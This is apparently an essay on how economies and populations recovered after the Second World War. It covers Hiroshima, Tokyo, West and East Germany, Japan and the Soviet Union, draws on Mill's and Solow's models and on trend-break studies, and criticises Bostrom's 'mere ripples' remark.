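*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) traces the recovery within Hiroshima using newly digitised records for individual city blocks. The bomb destroyed almost every structure within 2 kilometres of the centre, while many buildings on the outskirts survived. According to the city government, it had killed about 140,000 of an estimated 350,000 people by the end of 1945. Some outer districts gained population as survivors moved there, and the old centre became the emptiest part of the city. Takeda and Yamagishi found that the centre was again the main hub of work and housing within five years.

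The city centre's natural features, such as its altitude and access to water, did not explain its recovery. The study therefore built a model in which people choose where to live and work partly by looking ahead. A busy district attracts workers and residents because it is busy, so people will move to an empty one only if they expect others to do the same. The study estimated the strength of this attraction from residents' choices between 1955 and 1975, then checked the model against the Hiroshima of 1950. The model reproduced the recovery, but not when the attraction of busy places was removed.

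In the model, the centre could also have stayed empty. If everyone had expected that, nobody would have had much reason to return, so it would have come true. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that people expected a recovery because the city had rebuilding plans, a tram network, a famous ruined castle and owners with legal rights to their old plots. They can't observe those expectations directly, and the empty centre exists only in the model, so this explains how Hiroshima could have failed to recover but isn't evidence that it nearly did.

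A second study of the bombing is in some tension with this. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2004) tested whether cities have more than one stable size. If they do, a shock large enough to push a city past a threshold should change its size permanently. They found no sign of this in 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries. Cities usually recovered their prewar share of manufacturing and even the particular industries they had before.

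The two results can both be right. Davis and Weinstein compared whole cities, and a city can keep its total population while its centre moves. Their test also relied on what happened. If people all over Japan expected their cities to recover, the cities could all have recovered even though a different outcome was possible. The 2004 study does show that such outcomes were rare or absent among cities after this war.

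Smaller areas did not always recover so well. *Destruction from Above* (Harada, Ito and Smith, 2019) studies the firebombing of Tokyo, which killed about 100,000 people in 1945, most of them in a single raid on 10 March. Because of strong winds, canals, parks and poor visibility, some neighbourhoods burned down while others nearby were left intact. The paper measures the damage from American aerial photographs and compares neighbourhoods decades later, controlling for distance from the bombers' aiming points and from the Imperial Palace, which the crews had orders to spare.

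According to the 2019 draft, the most heavily bombed neighbourhoods still had higher unemployment, more crime (though not more burglary), less education, and fewer professionals and managers. In a survey, their residents also behaved less generously in experimental games and were less likely to come from families that had lived through the bombing. The draft suggests that the raids broke up communities by driving out the people who had held them together.

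Later results are a little weaker. In *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Smith calls the effects in the 2024 version of the study "modest" and notes that some vary from year to year. The heavily bombed neighbourhoods were also less likely to have a registered neighbourhood association. Smith suggests the damage may have lasted because rebuilding began slowly and the government had no programme to help or compensate victims.

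The Tokyo study does not contradict Davis and Weinstein, who measured the population of whole cities. Tokyo as a whole could regain its population while some of its neighbourhoods remained poorer than they would have been without the bombing. Smith's survey of research on other countries suggests that conditions after the bombing also matter. West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities did not, possibly because central planning held back the rebuilding of housing. American bombing had no measurable long-term effect on Vietnamese districts, but it did have one in Cambodia, because bombs that failed to explode in soft, fertile soil made some of the best land too dangerous to farm.

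### Peoples and communities that did not return

About 60 million people died in the Second World War, about 40 million of them in Eastern Europe, according to VoxEU. Later births offset these deaths in the population statistics, but the loss of those people was permanent.

The Jews of Europe are the clearest case of a people that did not recover. There were about 9.5 million of them in 1939 and fewer than 4 million in 1945, after Germany and its collaborators had murdered about 6 million. Today there are about 1.3 million. Most of the decline since 1945 is due to emigration, especially to Israel and the United States, and to low birth rates and assimilation, though the Holocaust had destroyed many of the communities that might have persuaded people to stay. Poland had more than 3 million Jews before the war and has fewer than 20,000 now. Even worldwide, there are fewer Jews than in 1939,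 although the world's population has more than tripled.

The German communities east of the Oder also disappeared, mostly through expulsion. According to VoxEU, 2 million people died or went missing in the process, though some historians estimate closer to half a million deaths. Germany's lost eastern provinces had 9 million inhabitants before the war, while recent Polish censuses have found only about 150,000 people in all of Poland who describe themselves as German.

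Breslau, the largest city in those provinces, had about 630,000 inhabitants in 1939, nearly all of them German. It became the Polish city of Wrocław, and its population passed the old figure in the 1980s. Some of the new inhabitants had lost their own homes when the Soviet Union annexed eastern Poland. Judged by size alone, Wrocław could fairly count as a slow recovery, but hardly any of Breslau's prewar inhabitants regained their home city.

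Whole countries in the region also took a long time to recover. The populations of Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia stagnated between 1939 and 1950, according to VoxEU, while those of Poland and Czechoslovakia fell by 10% to 20% and did not recover until the 1960s. Both countries had passed their prewar output long before then. In Czechoslovakia, most of the fall came from the expulsion of about 3 million Germans, who then helped raise Germany's population. National figures therefore need careful interpretation, because an expulsion can make a neighbouring country seem to recover faster even though it replaces none of the dead and costs millions of people their homes.

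The skills of the dead and the expelled were also hard to replace. Factories and shops in Eastern Europe had lost their owners, managers and trained workers, and the region had a severe shortage of young men to take over. Its economies grew again, but with different people running them.

### The "mere ripples" objection

Bostrom's remark about "mere ripples" covers all of these losses, including the Holocaust. Critics find the remark callous, and some think the problem goes beyond its wording.

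They connect it with Bostrom's 2013 argument about how many people might live in the future. He argued that if there is a 1% chance that 10^54 conscious beings could one day exist in computer simulations, then reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. One critic imagined a choice between two buttons, one that saves a billion living people from electrocution and one that very slightly reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe. By Bostrom's reasoning, one should press the second button and let the billion people die. Critics fear that people who regard past atrocities as ripples will more readily accept new ones for the sake of the distant future.

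A defender of Bostrom could reply that his claim was about humanity's long-run fate, and that it neither ranks these losses nor excuses anyone for causing them. Saying that the Black Death did not end European civilisation is no insult to its victims. Bostrom called the disasters on his list tragic for "the people immediately affected", and in his grid he classed genocide as terminal for the people who suffer it. Someone can believe both that the Holocaust was the worst crime in history and that humanity still had a long and open future in 1945.

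I think this reply is right as far as the long-run claim goes.

But Bostrom made the remark partly because he argued that these disasters had not much changed the total of human suffering or happiness, and this is harder to defend. The war killed about one in forty people then alive. That share is small only when compared with everyone who has ever lived or might live, and choosing that comparison is already a judgement about what matters. The phrase "the people immediately affected" is also too narrow, because it leaves out the Soviet women who could not find husbands and the Tokyo neighbourhoods that were still worse off decades later.

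The reply doesn't settle the case of the two buttons either, because there Bostrom's reasoning does rank one loss against another. That ranking comes from his estimate of how many people might live in the future and his willingness to multiply it by tiny probabilities, not from the history of the war. A person can therefore accept that humanity as a whole recovered after 1945 and still choose to save the billion.

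## Why did the damaged economies grow back so fast?

The speed of the recovery surprised people at the time, although an explanation had been in print for a century. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wrote about "the great rapidity with which countries recover from a state of devastation". He argued that people use up food, clothes and tools and make more, so most of England's wealth, measured by value, was less than a year old. He thought rapid recovery seemed mysterious only to people who imagined that a nation's wealth had been stored up long ago.

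An army that lays waste to a country therefore destroys mostly things that the inhabitants would soon have used up and replaced anyway. After the war they do the same work as before, but they have no stocks to live on, so they go short until the new goods are ready. Mill stressed that this was forced privation rather than thrift. He credited the idea to Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish clergyman who also wrote on economics.

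Mill expected a fast recovery only if the population survived both the war and the hunger after it, and had enough food to stay fit for work. The survivors also needed their old skills and knowledge, their land, and most of their longer-lasting buildings.

The biggest difference between 1848 and 1945 concerns Mill's condition about buildings. An industrial economy depends on power stations, railways and city housing that take decades to wear out, and bombers had targeted these, so Mill's argument applies less well to a bombed city than to a burnt harvest.

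### What the war left standing

Factories survived the war in better condition than the ruins around them suggested. Germany and Italy were the main targets of Allied strategic bombing in Europe, but according to VoxEU, industrial plant and equipment grew by 20% in Germany and 30% in Italy between 1936 and 1945. Both countries had invested heavily in arms production, which added more capital than they lost. Bombs also damaged buildings more than the machines inside. In what became West Germany, only about 6.5% of industrial machinery was seriously damaged, and the Allies later removed less than 4% of industrial capital as reparations.

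Transport was in a far worse state. When Germany surrendered, no bridge crossed the Rhine, according to a Bocconi University account of research by the economic historian Tamás Vonyó. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) traces the collapse of output to a change in Allied tactics in mid-1944, when bombers turned to power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways. The attacks left most factories standing but cut off their coal.

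| West Germany, 1936 = 100 | Industrial capital | Coal output |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 136 | 106 |
| 1946 | 116 | 46 |
| 1948 | 113 | 75 |
| 1950 | 122 | 96 |

In 1946 West German industry had 16% more capital than ten years earlier, but the mines were producing less than half as much coal. Even in late 1948, about 44% of West Germany's industrial machinery stood idle. An undamaged weaving mill cannot run without electricity, and a power station cannot generate it if its coal is stuck behind a broken railway line. Repairing the line gets both the mill and the power station running again, at a small fraction of the cost of rebuilding them.

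The loss of housing also held back production, because workers could not live near the factories. At the end of 1950, more than a fifth of the labour force in rural Schleswig-Holstein was out of work, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the industrial region of North Rhine-Westphalia. Japan's bottleneck was shipping, because its factories ran on imported raw materials and it had lost most of its merchant fleet.

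### How much could new capital explain?

The economist Robert Solow's growth model, published in 1956, gives a way to work out how much a loss of capital should matter. In a simple version, output is

Y = K^(1/3) × (AL)^(2/3),

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. The exponent on capital is one third because capital earns roughly a third of national income.

Suppose a war destroys 30% of the capital and nothing else. Output falls by about 11%, to 0.7^(1/3) ≈ 0.89 of its prewar level. The return on new capital is proportional to output divided by capital, so it rises by about 27% (0.89/0.70 ≈ 1.27). Even if the higher return doesn't lead people to save a larger share of their income, their savings add proportionately more to the smaller stock, and the economy grows faster than normal until it has made up the loss.

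If the population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% and capital wears out at 5%, the economy closes about 5.3% of the remaining gap each year, which is about two thirds of the sum of these rates. Half the gap closes in ln 2 / 0.053, or about 13 years. At the start of the recovery, output per head grows by about 2.7% a year instead of the usual 2%. It actually grew by about 7% in Japan, 11% in Germany and 12% in the Soviet Union.

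In the same model, an economy recovers as rapidly as Mill described if its capital wears out quickly. In an economy of grain, cloth and hand tools, half of the capital might need replacing every year, and half the gap would then close in about two years.

Some economists give capital a share of two thirds, to account for benefits of investment that its owners do not collect. This raises the initial loss to 21%, but makes recovery even slower, so that closing half the gap takes 26 years.

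West Germany's loss was close to the one in the example. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that capital per worker fell by 31% between 1944 and 1946, partly because of damage and dismantling and partly because millions of refugees and returning soldiers had to share what remained. On Solow's assumptions, this should have reduced output per head by about 12%, but they estimate that it fell by about two thirds. Comparing with 1944 exaggerates the damage somewhat, because German factories then relied on very long hours and the forced labour of millions of foreigners. Even so, lost capital can explain only a small part of the fall.

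The model can produce growth as fast as Germany's, but only after a much larger loss of capital than Germany suffered. German output per head in 1946 was 45% of its prewar level. For lost capital alone to cause that fall, the country would have had to lose about 91% of its capital per worker, and growth per head would then have started at more than 12% a year. So the speed of the recovery does not by itself rule out an explanation based on lost capital, but too many factories survived for that explanation to be right.

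From 1946 to 1950, West German output grew by about 20% a year while the capital stock grew by about 1%. Most of this growth must have come from putting idle machines and workers back to work. Growth in the 1950s is harder to explain, because investment was high by then. Eichengreen and Ritschl compared West Germany with Britain, which had suffered a much milder shock.

| Yearly growth, 1950–60 | West Germany | Britain |
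|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of labour | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| Capital per unit of labour | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Growth due to capital (a third of the line above) | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Growth left over | 5.4 points | 1.2 points |

West German output per unit of labour grew 4.6 percentage points a year faster than Britain's, and extra capital accounts for only about 0.4 of those points. Economists attribute the rest to faster growth in total factor productivity, or more output from the same capital and labour. Because this is measured as whatever is left over, it includes better technology and measurement errors as well as repaired bottlenecks. But West Germany still had a long way to recover in 1950, when its total factor productivity was about a third below the 1944 level and Britain's was only 5% below. By the 1960s, West German productivity was growing no faster than Britain's.

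Vonyó (2014), in *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder* (*Wirtschaftswunder* means "economic miracle"), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He finds that the growth of West German industry from 1938 to 1955 came entirely from additional labour and capital. The findings differ mostly because they cover different periods. Productivity collapsed at the end of the war and took about a decade to recover, so it contributed nothing to growth measured from 1938 to 1955 but a great deal to growth measured from 1946.

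### Jánossy's trendline

In the 1960s the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy proposed a general theory of such recoveries. He argued that an economy's potential output depends in the long run on the size of its workforce and on people's skills, which improve slowly and fairly steadily. War can destroy workplaces much faster than it destroys skills. Output then drops while potential output keeps rising, and any investment that puts skilled people back into suitable work brings unusually high returns. Growth stays high until output has caught up with potential, then slows to the rate at which skills improve. Economists call this temporary burst reconstruction growth.

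On this view, recovery continues well after output regains its prewar level. According to Harrison, Jánossy thought governments had misjudged their prospects by overlooking this. When output returned to its old level, some planners assumed the rapid growth was over. Others expected the growth of the 1950s to last, set their targets accordingly, and saw the slowdown of the 1960s as a failure.

Jánossy's account of the gap does not fit West Germany well. He expected a shortage of machinery relative to skilled workers, but West Germany had more machinery than before the war, much of it idle or in places where workers could not find housing. This does not refute the idea of a trendline, because an economy can also fall below its potential when machinery is unused.

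Eichengreen and Ritschl extended Germany's growth rate of 1900–13 and found that output per head returned to that path after the Second World War. But Crafts and Mills, in *Europe's Golden Age*, studied 17 rich countries from the late nineteenth century to 1989 and found that, with one exception, Western European incomes ended up higher than they would have been at the pre-1914 growth rate. Crafts and Mills agree that reconstruction contributed to the boom of 1951–73, along with catching up on the technology of richer countries, but a return to the old path alone would not have taken incomes above it.

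### Did the countries that fell furthest grow fastest?

Jánossy's theory can be tested by comparing countries. If he was right, those that the war had pushed furthest below their potential should have grown fastest afterwards, even allowing for how poor they were to begin with.

The economist Rolf Dumke ran such a test in *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder* (1990), using growth from 1950 to 1980 in 16 rich countries. He compared two explanations, reconstruction and the ability of poorer countries to grow faster by copying American technology, and found that both contributed substantially.

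Temin (2002), in *The Golden Age of European growth reconsidered*, put more weight on farming. He argued that thirty years of war and depression had interrupted industrialisation and left Western Europe with too many people on farms for its level of income. Output rose as they moved to more productive jobs. He tested whether growth in 15 countries could be explained by their income, their share of workers in farming, and the change in their output between 1938 and 1948. The farming share was often statistically significant, but the change in output was not.

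Eichengreen and Ritschl reran the test with the same data but could not reproduce the second result. In their version, both the farming share and the wartime shock were significant for the 1950s. Germany still grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the equation implied. When they allowed for this extra growth separately, the shock was no longer significant.

They argued that 1938 was a poor starting point because the German economy had not yet recovered from the First World War and the Depression. When they measured the shock from 1941 to 1946 instead, its estimated effect grew and Germany's unexplained growth shrank to about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Starting in 1941 is reasonable, but the result depends on that choice, and with only 15 countries, a single unusual one can also change it.

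A simpler calculation supports their view of Germany. The share of West German workers employed outside agriculture rose from 77.8% in 1950 to 86.7% in 1960. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that this shift would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth of nearly 8%, even if the workers who left had been adding nothing to farm output, which is the assumption most favorable to Temin.

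*Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (Vonyó, 2008) followed countries through successive periods, which gives more reliable estimates than a single comparison between them. Vonyó found that reconstruction explained most of the variation in growth among the core Western industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, and that labour force growth also contributed strongly. In the poorer countries at the edge of the Western economy, rapid growth from the late 1950s came mainly from modernisation of the kind Temin described.

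The two explanations overlap more than the tests suggest. Like Jánossy, Temin argues that war had pushed economies away from their normal development and that part of the boom was a return to it. They disagree about whether war mainly reduced output or mainly disrupted the movement of people off the land.

### The Marshall Plan and the currency reform

An economy that produces less than it could has room to grow, but the gap doesn't close on its own. Popular accounts usually credit American aid and market reforms with closing it.

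The Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion from 1948 onward, which was too late to start the recovery. VoxEU reports that industrial production had returned to its prewar level by 1947, at least in the victorious and neutral countries. Finland refused Marshall aid under Soviet pressure and was paying reparations to the Soviet Union, but its output per head had already passed its prewar level in 1946.

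The plan may have helped more through its conditions than through its money. Governments could use the aid to buy scarce raw materials and to invest without cutting welfare, but in return they had to open up trade and lift wartime controls. These controls had at first helped governments clear transport bottlenecks and avoid the kind of runaway inflation that followed the First World War. By the late 1940s, however, they had become an obstacle to further growth, according to VoxEU.

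The plan also made it possible to rebuild Germany, which had been Europe's main supplier of industrial machinery. Until 1947 Allied policy had held back German industry. French leaders, among others, had wanted reparations, and American aid helped persuade them to accept a German recovery instead. According to Bocconi University, Vonyó considers the aid insignificant within Germany and notes that it paid for investment in declining industries. Germany could still benefit from the change in Allied policy even if the money made little difference.

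Debt relief also helped Germany. The currency reform of 1948 and an international agreement in 1953 wrote down its debts. West Germany's public debt stayed below 25% of national income until the 1970s, while Britain's was 175% at the start of the postwar period. The West German government could therefore keep taxes lower and worry less about paying foreign creditors.

The currency reform replaced the nearly worthless Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark in June 1948. At the same time Ludwig Erhard, who ran economic policy in the American and British zones, lifted many price controls. Goods that traders had been hoarding appeared in shop windows almost overnight. The two changes probably helped put idle capacity to work, since firms had little reason to produce goods for money that bought almost nothing.

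The reform was less of a break with the past than its reputation suggests. The authorities kept the prices of coal, electricity and rail transport fixed and held down rents. Erhard had been planning for a postwar economy since 1943, with money from German industry. Eichengreen and Ritschl cite this continuity as evidence against the American economist Mancur Olson's theory that dictatorship and defeat had broken up the cartels, unions and lobbies that usually slow an economy down. In their account, most of these groups soon returned. Unions reorganised along the lines of the 1920s, and many of the people who had run the war economy went on to run German business. The large banks that the Americans had split up merged again after 1955. Parliament did not pass a general law against cartels until 1957, and the law copied many of its exceptions from laws of the 1930s.

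In *West German Growth and Institutions 1945-90*, the economist Wendy Carlin views the reforms more favourably. Comparing the period with the 1920s, she stresses that West German policymakers opened the country to trade and gave up their traditional support for cartels. Eichengreen and Ritschl's evidence weakens the point about cartels but has little bearing on trade. Their own suggestion, that stable institutions made the recovery possible, is also incomplete, because Britain kept its institutions too but grew slowly.

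### Refugees, migrants and Japan's reforms

West Germany also had a growing supply of workers. At first, many of the millions of refugees and expellees could find only farm work or none at all. As towns rebuilt their housing, they could move to industrial jobs. Vonyó thinks the state contributed most to the recovery by rebuilding city housing and resettling refugees. More Germans arrived from the East until the Berlin Wall stopped them in 1961, after which West German employers recruited abroad.

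Extra workers alone can't explain the boom. Total labour grew by about 1% a year in the 1950s, which, at a labour share of two thirds, added about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. The new workers mattered more because they let firms expand without running short of staff. High unemployment in the early 1950s may also have weakened the unions' bargaining position.

In Japan, the American-led occupation made larger changes than Erhard attempted. It bought farmland from landlords and sold it cheaply to tenants, legalised trade unions, and broke up the family holding companies that had controlled much of industry. By 1948 the United States wanted Japan as a strong ally, so it dropped most of the remaining break-ups and scaled back its demands for reparations. In 1949 the American banker Joseph Dodge imposed a balanced budget and a fixed exchange rate, which stopped inflation but cut demand.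 The Korean War then brought a large volume of American military orders from 1950.

So much changed in so few years that nobody can say with confidence how much each change contributed. Japan's main bottleneck had been imported raw materials, and the Korean War orders supplied dollars to buy them. But the orders cannot explain the first stage of the recovery, because total income had roughly regained its mid-1930s level by 1950. Land reform made Japan much more equal, but that does not show that it sped up the recovery.

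### The Soviet Union recovered without reform

The Soviet Union is the best test of whether recovery required Western aid or market reform. It had neither after the war, but its output per head passed the prewar level in 1948, a year before France's and two years before Italy's. Harrison writes that it was also the only European country involved in the war that went through no significant political, social or economic change immediately afterwards.

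If anything, Soviet institutions got worse. Stalin reversed the small freedoms farmers had gained during the war, kept harsh labour laws in force, and expanded forced labour. The country got some outside resources by dismantling factories in East Germany and taking other reparations, but these did not reform its institutions, and many of the machines were of little use once they arrived.

Harrison's explanation is close to Jánossy's. The Second World War was the latest in a series of disasters that included the First World War, the civil war, the seizure of peasant farms from 1929 and the mass killings of 1937. Each had held Soviet output below what the country could produce. By 1945 the gap was large, and even a badly run economy could grow quickly by closing it.

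How much of the later growth counts as recovery depends on the period used for the trend. Soviet output per worker grew by 3.8% a year from 1946 to 1961, but by only 2.0% a year from 1928 to 1973 and 1.3% from 1913 to 1973. Measured against either of the longer trends, about half or more of the growth from 1946 to 1961 was catching up. Observers in the 1950s who looked only at recent growth expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States.

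Harrison points out that a backlog doesn't guarantee growth, because many countries never use theirs. He suggests that the war allowed Stalin to rule with less terror. In 1937 the police could not tell who was disloyal, so they killed huge numbers of people on weak suspicion, including thousands of managers and engineers. The German invasion forced millions of people to choose a side, and afterwards the police could single out those who had collaborated or failed to resist.

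Party files support the claim that repression became more selective, but they do not show how much this contributed to output. Still, the Soviet case shows that an economy can regain its prewar level without market reform or a humane government. It is weaker evidence about whether such an economy can keep growing once the backlog is gone.

### Lasting damage in East Germany

East Germany had a skilled workforce and an industrial base, but it still fell behind. In 1944 it had 43% more industrial capital than in 1936. Eichengreen and Ritschl find that Soviet dismantling then only cancelled the wartime additions. In 1946 industrial capital was still about 2% above its 1936 level.

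The division of Germany did more lasting harm. East German industry was highly specialised and had depended on western Germany for parts, materials and most of its customers. The new border cut these connections. West German firms lost suppliers and customers too, but they had the larger home market and could trade with the rest of Western Europe.

Thousands of firms and many skilled workers then left for the West. The carmaker Auto Union, which later became Audi, started again in Bavaria after losing its plants in Saxony. Each departure gave others less reason to stay. The damage was irreparable, according to VoxEU.

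East Germany had central planning and heavy reparations as well as division, and it is hard to separate their effects. VoxEU attributes Eastern Europe's falling behind less to socialism than to low investment and a shortage of workers. But part of that shortage came from people fleeing communist rule. East Germany is therefore evidence that broken economic ties and emigration can do lasting damage, but weaker evidence that division alone caused all the damage there.

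### What recovery depended on

Four conditions stand out in these cases: most people survived, their skills and knowledge survived, undamaged countries could help or trade, and the fighting stopped and left a government able to rebuild. Showing that any one of them was necessary requires a case where it was missing and recovery failed.

Peace under a working government comes closest to passing this test. Russia's recovery after the First World War began only in 1922, when the civil war was largely over and the government had restored private trade. Both changes came at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. Economies also recovered under Stalin's dictatorship and under military occupation, so the government did not have to be democratic or even native. Under occupation, however, German industry did poorly while Allied policy held it back.

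Help from undamaged countries was useful but not always necessary. Finland recovered without Marshall aid, and the Soviet Union recovered with little outside help. Smaller or more specialised economies needed outside help more. The United States shipped coal across the Atlantic in 1946–47 to relieve Europe's shortage, and Japan could not run its factories without imports. Even the Soviet Union had undamaged territory in the Urals and Siberia, where it had moved much of its arms industry. Every country that recovered in this period had some intact region to draw on, at home or abroad.

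The historical cases show only that partial losses of skills and knowledge do harm. Poland and Czechoslovakia lost many managers and trained workers but still regained their prewar output. Solow's model suggests why a larger loss would be different. In the model, a country that loses 30% of its capital sees output fall by 11% and then recover. If the level of technology, A, falls by 30%, output drops by about 21% at once, then sinks to 30% below its old path because the less productive economy can no longer maintain all its capital. The model includes no way to regain the lost knowledge. In practice, people could relearn it from books or from foreigners, if these survived.

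Mill thought the most important condition for recovery was that most people survive. This is also the hardest condition to test, because no country in the war lost enough of its population to show how many survivors a recovery needs. Recovery must become impossible at some level of loss, since somebody has to do the rebuilding, but the Soviet Union lost about one in eight of its people and regained its output within three years. Hiroshima lost about 40% of its inhabitants and recovered with the help of people from elsewhere in Japan. A country with losses that high everywhere could not draw on such help from within.

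## Did the world wars change long-run growth?

A damaged country can get help from less damaged ones, but humanity as a whole has no outside source of help, so it matters whether the wars slowed growth worldwide. One claim is that they hardly did, and that the upward trends that began with the industrial revolution continued almost unchanged through both wars.

The charts that best support this claim come from Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* They follow six measures of human well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000: life expectancy, GDP per head, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies, and military capacity, which is a proxy for technology. All six are nearly flat until about 1800 and then improve steeply. Life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialization, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial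 peak. Neither world war appears as a change of anything like that size. On a further chart, of world population, the Second World War is only "a small kink in the upward curve".

The kink is small because population was growing fast. Muehlhauser estimates that the war killed about 2.9% of the world's people. In the 1930s the world's population was growing by about 1% a year, so the deaths equaled roughly three years of growth.

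Charts on this scale could hardly have shown anything else, though. On a 30-centimetre-wide chart of 3,000 years, the Second World War takes up about half a millimetre. The historian Ian Morris's figures for energy and military capacity cover only the leading regions of East and West, and have no data points between 1900 and 2000, so they skip both wars. Military capacity is also an odd measure of war damage, since the atomic bomb increases it. Muehlhauser also wanted to include happiness and social ties, but found no long-run data on either.

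The share of European countries that were democratic was only slightly higher after the Second World War than before it, though democracy is the measure on which one might most expect the war to have had an effect. By Harrison's count, 11 of 22 countries were on the democratic side of zero on a standard index of democracy and autocracy in 1938, and 14 of 25 were in 1950. West Germany and Italy had become democracies, but Poland and Czechoslovakia had become one-party states.

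A disaster can also cause a loss that doesn't show up on a chart, by preventing an improvement that was about to happen. Muehlhauser concedes this but doubts that it ever happened on a large scale. He argues that the industrial revolution needed several things to come together and that some of them were probably missing before 1760, so no earlier disaster is likely to have prevented it. This argument is reasonable for the fall of Rome, but it doesn't work for 1914, when industry, science and world trade were all in place and growth could well have been faster without a war.

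Muehlhauser is cautious about drawing conclusions about worse disasters. He got his danger threshold of 15% of the world's population by multiplying the 4.1% killed by the First World War and the influenza pandemic by four and rounding down, and he calls the choice of four somewhat arbitrary. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who compared humanity to someone looking after a sapling without knowing much about saplings. Even if this person knew that losing 40% of its branches wouldn't kill the sapling outright, they couldn't be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood.

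### The world by decade

The growth rates by decade below are calculated from estimates of world output, in 1990 dollars, that the economist Bradford DeLong published in 1998. Muehlhauser used the same estimates for his chart of GDP per head.

| Year | World population (billions) | World output (trillions) | Output per head | Yearly growth per head since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.63 | $1.10 | $679 | |
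| 1920 | 1.81 | $1.73 | $956 | 1.7% |
| 1930 | 1.99 | $2.25 | $1,134 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 2.21 | $3.00 | $1,356 | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 2.52 | $4.08 | $1,622 | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | $6.86 | $2,270 | 3.4% |
| 1970 | 3.70 | $12.14 | $3,282 | 3.8% |

The growth rate barely changes up to 1950, even though the period includes both wars and the Great Depression. This is partly because the world total combines ruined economies with thriving ones. American output, for example, grew by more than half between 1940 and 1950. The table also has no figures for the worst years, and by 1950 much of Europe had already recovered.

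DeLong's series is smoother than most. He added an allowance for new kinds of goods, which ordinary price statistics tend to miss, and this raises his growth estimates throughout. Maddison made no such allowance, and in his figures world output per head grew by 1.3% a year from 1870 to 1913, 0.9% from 1913 to 1950, and 2.9% from 1950 to 1973. So whether growth appears to have slowed between 1913 and 1950 depends on whose figures one uses.

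After 1950, however, growth per head roughly doubled in one series and tripled in the other, while population growth rose to about 2% a year. The claim that the trends barely bent is therefore wrong for the postwar decades.

### Does a shock fade?

World averages can't show whether a particular country returned to its old path. Economists use long national data series to test statistically whether a shock to output fades with time or permanently changes the path.

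In a simple version, let *u* be the gap between a country's output and its trend. Each year the gap is

*u*(this year) = *ρ* × *u*(last year) + a new shock.

Suppose a war leaves output 20% below trend. If *ρ* is 0.9, a tenth of the remaining gap closes each year, so output is about 7% below trend after ten years and 2% below after twenty. If *ρ* is 1, output keeps growing at its old rate but stays 20% below its old path. Economists call this a unit root.

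The two cases are hard to tell apart because a *ρ* of 0.97 looks much like 1 in a century of noisy data. A third possibility is that output may return reliably to its trend after small shocks, while the trend itself jumps or changes slope once or twice a century. A test that assumes a single unchanging trend will tend to misclassify this as a unit root.

Ben-David and Papell (1995), in *The great wars, the great crash, and steady state growth*, allowed for one such break in Maddison's series for each of 16 rich countries. They were testing whether growth rates stay constant over the long run, which had been a basic assumption of postwar growth theory. The break came with the Second World War for Japan and most of continental Europe, with the First World War for Britain, Sweden and Finland, and at the start of the Depression for the United States, Canada and Australia.

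One break per country was too few to separate the war from the later slowdown, so Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, allowed two. For every possible pair of years, they fitted a trend whose level and slope could change in both years, measured how strongly output returned to it, and kept the pair that made the return look strongest. Choosing the breaks this way will make output seem to return to a trend even in random data, so they ran the same search on 5,000 artificial series with a unit root and no breaks to see how strong a result chance alone would give.

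With two breaks they could reject a unit root in 24 of 32 cases (total output and output per head for each country), compared with 16 when they allowed only one. These are the results for output per head up to 1989:

| Country | Break years | Yearly growth before the first break | Between the breaks | After the second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1891, 1927 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Austria | 1944, 1959 | 1.1% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
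| Belgium | 1916, 1939 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Britain | 1918, 1945 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Canada | 1908, 1928 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Denmark | 1939, 1975 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Finland | 1916, 1943 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.3% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 1944, 1958 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Italy | 1942, 1966 | 1.0% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
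| Netherlands | 1939, 1975 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Norway | 1917, 1939 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Sweden | 1916, 1963 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Switzerland | 1921, 1944 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The two world wars affected France's long-run growth differently. Output fell sharply in the First World War and then rebounded to the old path, so the test found no break there. After the Second World War, output passed the old path by the 1950s and kept growing quickly until 1974. Even after the slowdown, it grew faster than before 1939.

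Most of the other countries also ended up growing faster than they had at first. On average, growth per head rose from 1.3% a year before the first break to 2.4% after the second. Over fifty years, that difference makes a country about 70% richer than it would otherwise have been. The faster growth after 1945 is as much a departure from the old trend as an equal slowdown would have been, and people would readily call such a slowdown lasting damage.

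### The American exception

The idea of a steady long-run trend comes largely from American data. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that a constant growth rate fitted to American GDP per head from 1880 to 1929 predicts its level in the late 1980s very closely, despite the Depression and the Second World War in between.

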